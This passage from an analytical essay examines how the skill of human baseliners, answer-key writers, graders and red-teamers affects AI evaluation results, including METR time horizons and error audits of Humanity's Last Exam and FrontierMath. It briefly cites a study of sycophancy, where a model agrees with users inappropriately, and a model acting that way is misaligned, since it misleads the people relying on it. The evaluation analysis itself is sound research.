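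The time limit also changes the earlier result about faster experts. If all four engineers were twice as fast, they would need 2, 3, 6 and 10 hours. Three would now finish within eight hours, and the task's length would be 3.3 hours. Doubling their speed would shorten the task by only a third, rather than half, because the calculation would now include an engineer who had previously exceeded the limit.

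Many of the failures METR leaves out reveal little about the task, but some people failed because the task was hard. METR could treat an eight-hour failure as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, which would increase its estimates of task length. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. In a later comparison of different fields, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did count a task as longer if fewer people succeeded at it.

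Kwa and colleagues think they may have underestimated the pace of progress because failures are most common on long tasks. The table gives the likely direction of each error.

| Error | Recorded human times | Measured AI ability | Measured pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseliners equally slow on all tasks | too long | too high | unaffected |
| Baseliners slow mainly on long tasks | too long for long tasks | too high for recent models | too fast |
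| Strongest baseliners on the hardest tasks | too short for long tasks | too low for recent models | too slow |
| Failed attempts left out | too short, mostly for long tasks | too low, mostly for recent models | too slow |
| Higher pay for longer reported times | too long for some estimated tasks | too high for recent models | too fast |
| Random errors at the top of the range | too long for the longest tasks | too high for the best models | too fast |

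The two corrections with published estimates would roughly cancel. Raising a horizon by 28% to 47% to account for failures and then cutting it by 30% for random errors leaves it between 10% lower and 3% higher. This is partly luck, since the two analyses used different methods and the 30% is very uncertain. Still, the fact that better engineers would be faster is not enough to show that METR's horizons are too high.

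### Baselines for longer tasks

METR is working on a successor, Time Horizon 2.0. In an undated job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR expected to be running it on models within six to 18 months, but didn't mention how it would get human times. METR was still recruiting contractors in August 2026 to attempt tasks as well as build them, so it presumably plans to time people on at least some tasks.

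METR will probably rely on estimates for many of the longest tasks, as it apparently did in its November 2026 update. One of the paper's authors had already commented under the contributor's post that METR would probably move to a different kind of safety argument before it had baselines for every task.

New baselines might also not be comparable with the old ones. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that engineers used to AI are now slower without it. In its example, a task that took people eight hours in 2024 takes them 20 hours without AI today. The figures may be illustrative, but if METR timed its new tasks with engineers like these, the tasks would look 2.5 times too long by the old standard. At a doubling time of 89 days, that would overstate AI progress by about four months.

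Paying more might not solve this problem, since the best engineers probably use AI at least as much as anyone else. METR could let baseliners use AI, as Mercor's unnamed client does, but the times would then depend on which tools were available that month. It could also ask new baseliners to repeat some of the old tasks, measure how much slower they are, and adjust the new times accordingly, but that would take some of the expert hours METR needs for the longer tasks.

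## How expert skill affects answer keys, grading and red-teaming

Human completion times matter only for tests that rate a task by how long people need. Many other tests compare a model's answer with a reference answer or have someone grade it, and in red-teaming a person looks for dangerous behaviour directly. An evaluator that lost its best experts could get less reliable results from any of these methods. Slow baseliners make AI look more capable than it is, but wrong reference answers usually make it look less capable.

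### Writing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on subjects from classics to chemistry. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised it. The two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The contributors competed for prizes and could become co-authors.

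Each contributor submitted a question, its answer and a detailed solution. Several leading models then attempted the question, and it went forward only if they failed to answer it correctly. About 13,000 questions passed this stage, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field gave each of these one to three reviews, mainly to help the author make it precise. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final set.

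Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* checked whether a question followed the guidelines, but they didn't have to confirm that the whole solution was right. According to an earlier version of the paper (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they could skip verifying a solution if it would take more than five minutes. This was a practical way to get through 13,000 submissions, but five minutes isn't enough to check a graduate-level derivation. The accuracy of many answers therefore depended largely on the person who wrote them.

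Testing the questions on models first probably made the problem worse. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers, and the benchmark keeps only the questions models fail. If models get 80% of the other 950 right, 190 of those remain. Models will hardly ever match a wrong reference answer, so nearly all of the 50 remain too. The share of wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%, although the contributors are as skilled as before. Any benchmark filtered this way will collect errors unless someone checks the remaining questions carefully.

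### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Before releasing HLE, the organisers recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They revised or removed questions with the kinds of fault the students found, then repeated this with another 200. They estimate that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public set. The students were presumably less senior than many of the reviewers, but they had time to work through each problem, which may have mattered more than seniority.

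FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, used human reviewers and AI to compare HLE's biology and chemistry answers with published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI report an error rate of about 18% from a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as faulty.

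That rule overstates errors, because even good reviewers sometimes object to a correct answer. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently object to 10% of sound questions, at least one of them will object to 27%. But a majority can also be wrong. In several cases, confirming the answer depended on something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper. For questions like these, an evaluator may need one particular specialist rather than three competent ones.

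*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts checked each question, answer and solution, and several AI models attempted the questions as a cross-check. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to faulty questions, and a third group chose between the proposals or combined them. *HLE-Verified* accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

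Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so they don't show that 46% of HLE's answers were wrong. The models' results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 percentage points on the items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed, but by only about 10 points on the whole test. If its score on the other items stayed the same, these items made up about 26% of the test. The same calculation gives 26% to 29% for five of the other six models with published scores, and 24% for the sixth. About a quarter of HLE's items therefore seem to have had a fault that could change a score, which is close to the other audits' estimates for biology and chemistry.

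Some of the faults seem to have been made by people who knew the subject well. One question asked how often a language model should accept text proposed by an identical copy of itself. The reference answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer hardware can introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, since the question was about the algorithm and not the hardware. The question's writer evidently knew how these systems behave in practice, and a lower-paid or less experienced writer might never have thought of the hardware differences.

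The 689 uncertain questions are the best evidence that expertise was in short supply, because Zhai and colleagues labelled each with the kind of specialist who might settle it. But they also classed questions as uncertain when experts couldn't agree or when the subject had no firm standard of proof, as in much of the humanities. More specialists would have settled some of the 689, but nobody knows how many.

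Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so they had an interest in the results. Their corrections don't appear to favour Qwen, whose score rose by 8.2 points, near the bottom of the range for the seven models.

### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath contained errors even though OpenAI funded it and expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

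Errors were slightly less common in Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, than in the easier tiers. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the easier tiers (43%). If errors came mainly from asking mathematicians to work at the limit of their ability, Tier 4 should have had the higher error rate.

A model answers a FrontierMath problem by submitting a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets one point or none. A single mistake in the problem writer's calculation can therefore make the reference answer useless, even if the rest of the mathematics is excellent.

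Finding such slips takes many hours of expert work. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. If solving a problem independently takes five hours on average, checking all 350 original problems this way once would take 1,750 hours and cost $262,500 at $150 an hour. The $70,000 that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch to improve FrontierMath would have paid for checking about 93 problems.

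AI has reduced the expert work this takes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that a May 2026 review, done with help from AI, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The final 42% may be higher because people found errors that AI had missed or because it includes errors that weren't fatal. Either way, the flags meant mathematicians could focus on the problems most likely to be wrong.

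| Benchmark | Checked by | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, public set | Students, with authors and organisers | 15.4% estimated disagreement | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | Several expert reviewers | about 18%, or 25% if one dissent is enough | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | FutureHouse reviewers and AI | about 29% wrong or misleading | The Decoder |
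| HLE, all questions | Expert teams and AI | 46% revised, 28% uncertain | Zhai and colleagues |
| FrontierMath | Epoch, with AI assistance | 42% corrected or removed | Epoch AI |

The table can't show which benchmark is more accurate, because each audit counted different things. It also can't show whether better pay would have prevented errors, because nobody compared question writers paid different rates for the same kind of question. Giving reviewers more time might have helped more than raising the writers' pay.

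### What wrong reference answers do to a score

If a share r of reference answers is wrong, and a model never gets credit for those questions, a model whose true success rate is p scores

(1 − r) × p

If a quarter of the answers in an answer key are wrong, a perfect model scores 75%. Two models that answer 80% and 60% of the questions correctly score 60% and 45%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15.

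When Zhai and colleagues corrected questions in HLE, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2's from 33.4% to 43.3%. No model overtook another on the whole test, so the original would have served almost as well for ranking them. On the corrected questions alone, though, GPT-5.2 went from well behind Gemini to slightly ahead. Such errors are less likely to even out when an evaluator tests one narrow subject, because there are fewer questions.

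A company choosing a model for chemistry homework can tolerate a score that is ten points too low. But on a test of knowledge useful for making a weapon, the same error could make a dangerous model look safe enough to release.

### Errors in grading

A good reference answer doesn't help if the grader misreads the model's response, and many tasks have no single right answer anyway. Let p be the share of responses that are truly correct, s the share of correct responses the grader accepts and f the share of wrong ones the grader accepts. Then

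observed score = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. A careful grader who accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones gives it 59%:

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59

A less careful grader who accepts 90% of correct responses and 25% of wrong ones gives it 64%:

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.64

Less careful grading can raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's. The same grader would give 44.5% to a model that is right 30% of the time and 83.5% to one that is right 90% of the time. Grading errors also shrink any true difference between two models, multiplying it by s − f. A ten-point difference becomes nine points with the careful grader and 6.5 with the less careful one.

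If an evaluator knew s and f, it could recover the true rate:

p = (observed score − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the less careful grader, (0.64 − 0.25) ÷ 0.65 recovers 0.60. But to learn s and f, the evaluator needs responses whose correct grades it knows, and it usually needs an expert to supply those grades.

Rare failures are even harder to grade reliably. If ten of 1,000 medical answers are dangerous, the careful grader catches nine or ten of them and wrongly flags about 50 safe answers. The less careful one misses two or three dangerous answers and wrongly flags 99 safe ones. The true danger rate is 1%, but the careful grader would report about 6% and the less careful one about 11%, despite missing more of the dangerous answers.

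### Experts and less expert graders

The most useful experiment would compare experts' and less skilled people's grades for the same AI responses with grades known to be right. Such experiments seem to be rare, and the closest evidence comes from related tasks.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" in a text refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers on Prolific who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, while those who didn't got 69.0%. Local students with expertise in English got 80.8%, though English apparently wasn't their first language. The study suggests that Prolific's description of "English language" expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. Some crowdworkers also may not have paid attention.

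This task was labelling rather than grading, but the result is a reason for caution about hiring experts by ticking a box on a platform. If graders had these accuracy rates and were equally likely to err in either direction, a ten-point difference between two models would shrink to about six points in the students' grades and four in the crowdworkers'. This could happen even if the evaluator's report truthfully described every grader as an expert. A screening test like METR's would probably catch the problem.

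Experts also disagree with each other. For OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had specialists compare pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and the team's automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time.

The difference in accuracy is probably larger. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, there are no ties and everyone's mistakes are independent. If each expert is right with probability a, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

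a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

This gives a ≈ 0.82 for the experts, and a similar calculation gives about 0.75 for the automated grader. On these assumptions, the experts are more accurate by about eight points. But two lawyers may prefer different contracts without either being wrong, in which case the calculation understates the experts' accuracy.

*Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025) found that a model can score well against reference labels and still disagree with experts. It tested models that classify descriptions of traffic accidents. Of the specialised models, the most accurate (83%) agreed least with the experts (82%), while two others reached 90% agreement. The percentages would fit a sample of 49 descriptions, in which case the gap between 82% and 90% would be only four descriptions. The most accurate model's agreement with one expert was barely better than chance, so an evaluator that had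 hired only that expert might have rejected the model.

### Automated graders

*Asking the Right Questions* (2025) used a language model to check whether templates for referring patients to specialists included the items in experts' own versions. Three clinical reviewers fully agreed with 94.1% of the model's matches and rejected 1.3%. The model was wrong about one of the 56 items it marked as missing. The choice of model mattered, since in an earlier test the reviewers completely disagreed with 7% of another model's matches.

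These results are impressive, but they cover an easy part of the job. Experts had already decided which questions a referral should ask, and the automated grader only had to match the same questions in different words. It couldn't have detected a question the experts had forgotten. In this kind of grading, losing good specialists would mainly make the answer key worse.

An automated grader's mistakes can also be biased in one direction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. Its grader matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 responses, but it was more likely than they were to treat a borderline response as inappropriate agreement. Grading more responses wouldn't remove that bias. The human graders agreed with each other 94% of the time after discussing the difficult cases, so they may have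 disagreed more at first.

Whether such errors matter depends on the conclusion. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) tested a method for shortening the text a model reads and found that it made almost no difference. Two people rechecked 125 of the study's 877 automated grades, including 100 chosen at random and others where a different grade was most likely to affect the result. Their grades changed some individual results but not the main finding, which gave good reason to trust it.

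### Finding flaws in ten days or 44

In red-teaming, nobody hands the tester a response to grade. Someone has to find the flaw first. If a tester has a chance q of finding it each day, the chance of finding it within n days is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An expert with a 20% chance of success each day has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten days. Someone with a 5% daily chance needs about 44 days to reach the same 89%, so an evaluator could pay the expert up to about 4.4 times as much per day without spending more in total. A physician who charges $250 an hour, the top of Mercor's range, costs 3.2 times the American federal maximum, so she would be worth hiring if the difference in skill were this large.

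The formula treats each day as an independent attempt with the same chance of success, which overstates the less skilled tester's chances over many days. Suppose he has a 10% daily chance of finding any flaw in one half of the total but would never recognise those in the other half. His chance of finding a given flaw on the first day is still 5%, but after 44 days it is only about 50%, and another month would add almost nothing. Hiring 44 testers for one day each has the same weakness if they all share his training. Experts have blind spots too, so two experts from different fields may find more than one expert working for twice as long.

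Failing to find a flaw is stronger evidence that it is absent when the tester is more skilled. If an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain flaw, ten days of testing without finding it should reduce that estimate to about 10% if the expert did the work, but only to 37% if the other tester did. A report that ten days of red-teaming found no serious problem is therefore hard to interpret unless it describes who did the testing.

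The figures of 20% and 5% are invented. A limited search found no study that gave experts and novices the same model and equal time, then counted the flaws each group found. The fourfold difference isn't absurd, since METR's maintainers beat outside contractors by more than that. But the maintainers knew the code, whereas an expert in toxicology may know no more about a new model than anyone else. A persistent amateur or an automated search might be better than a professor at finding flaws that depend on how a model responds to unusual requests. Judging whether the result is dangerous still takes a specialist, as with the British institute's anthrax recipe.

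### Combining cheap grades with expert checks

Competition from labs matters less if evaluators need very few experts. For grading, there is a good statistical argument that they can manage with fewer by using a simple form of prediction-powered inference.

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 responses graded cheaply, by a language model or by less skilled people. It then takes a separate random sample of 200 responses from the same model and has both the cheap grader and an expert grade each one. The corrected score is

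cheap score on the 2,000 + (expert score on the 200 − cheap score on the 200)

If the cheap grader passes 56% of the 2,000 answers, but its pass rate is six percentage points higher than the experts' on the 200 that both graded, the corrected score is 50%. The large sample limits random variation, and the small one measures the cheap grader's bias.

To see how precise this is, suppose the true score is near 50%, the two graders disagree on 10% of responses, and the disagreements go equally often in each direction. The variance of the corrected score is

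0.25 ÷ 2,000 + 0.10 ÷ 200 = 0.000625

The 0.25 is the variance of a single pass-or-fail grade when half of responses pass. The 0.10 is the variance of the difference between the two graders, which is zero for nine responses in ten and plus or minus one for the rest. Expert grades alone would have a variance of 0.25 ÷ n, or 0.000625 when n is 400. So 200 expert checks give the same precision as 400 expert grades alone, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points rather than the 3.5 that 200 expert grades alone would give.

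More cheap grades would add little, and the quality of the cheap grader matters much more. Even with unlimited cheap grades, the 200 checks would be only as informative as 500 expert grades, because the remaining error comes from the small number of checks.

| Disagreement with experts | Expert grades that 200 checks are worth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 667 |
| 8% | 476 |
| 10% | 400 |
| 20% | 222 |
| 34% | 137 |

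The sycophancy grader is close to the 8% row, and GDPval's automated grader matches the 34% row. In the 34% row, the method gives a less precise score than the 200 expert grades would alone. If the evaluator gave the cheap grades less weight, the score would be about as precise as one based on 220 expert grades. Cheap grading therefore currently saves very few expert hours on difficult professional work. It saves the most where the task is simple or experts have already written down what a good answer contains.

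The correction also can't fix experts' mistakes, because it treats their judgments as correct. If all the experts accept 90% of correct responses and 25% of wrong ones, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly will score about 64%. Collecting ten times as many grades of both kinds would make the evaluator more confident in the 64% score. Having two experts grade each response would help only if they make different mistakes.

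Each expert also has more influence when there are fewer of them. One expert grade moves the corrected score by half a point, ten times as much as one cheap grade. If five careful experts share the 200 checks, replacing one with a less careful expert raises the score in the example by about one point, which is well within the margin of error. Replacing all five this way raises it by five points.

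An evaluator would also have to repeat the checks for each new model, because its mistakes may be harder for the cheap grader to detect. For the 45 language models in the NOHARM study, 200 checks each would total 9,000. Rare dangers also require more checks. If 1% of responses are dangerous, a random sample of 200 would contain two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The evaluator would need to send experts the most suspicious responses as well as the random sample, as the LongMemEval study did.

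Even so, halving the expert hours lets an evaluator pay twice as much per hour on the same budget. If each check takes an hour, $100,000 pays for 400 checks at $250 or 200 checks at $500. The $500 rate is twice the most that Mercor advertises for physicians. A federal agency hiring directly couldn't do this, because its pay limit applies however few hours it needs.
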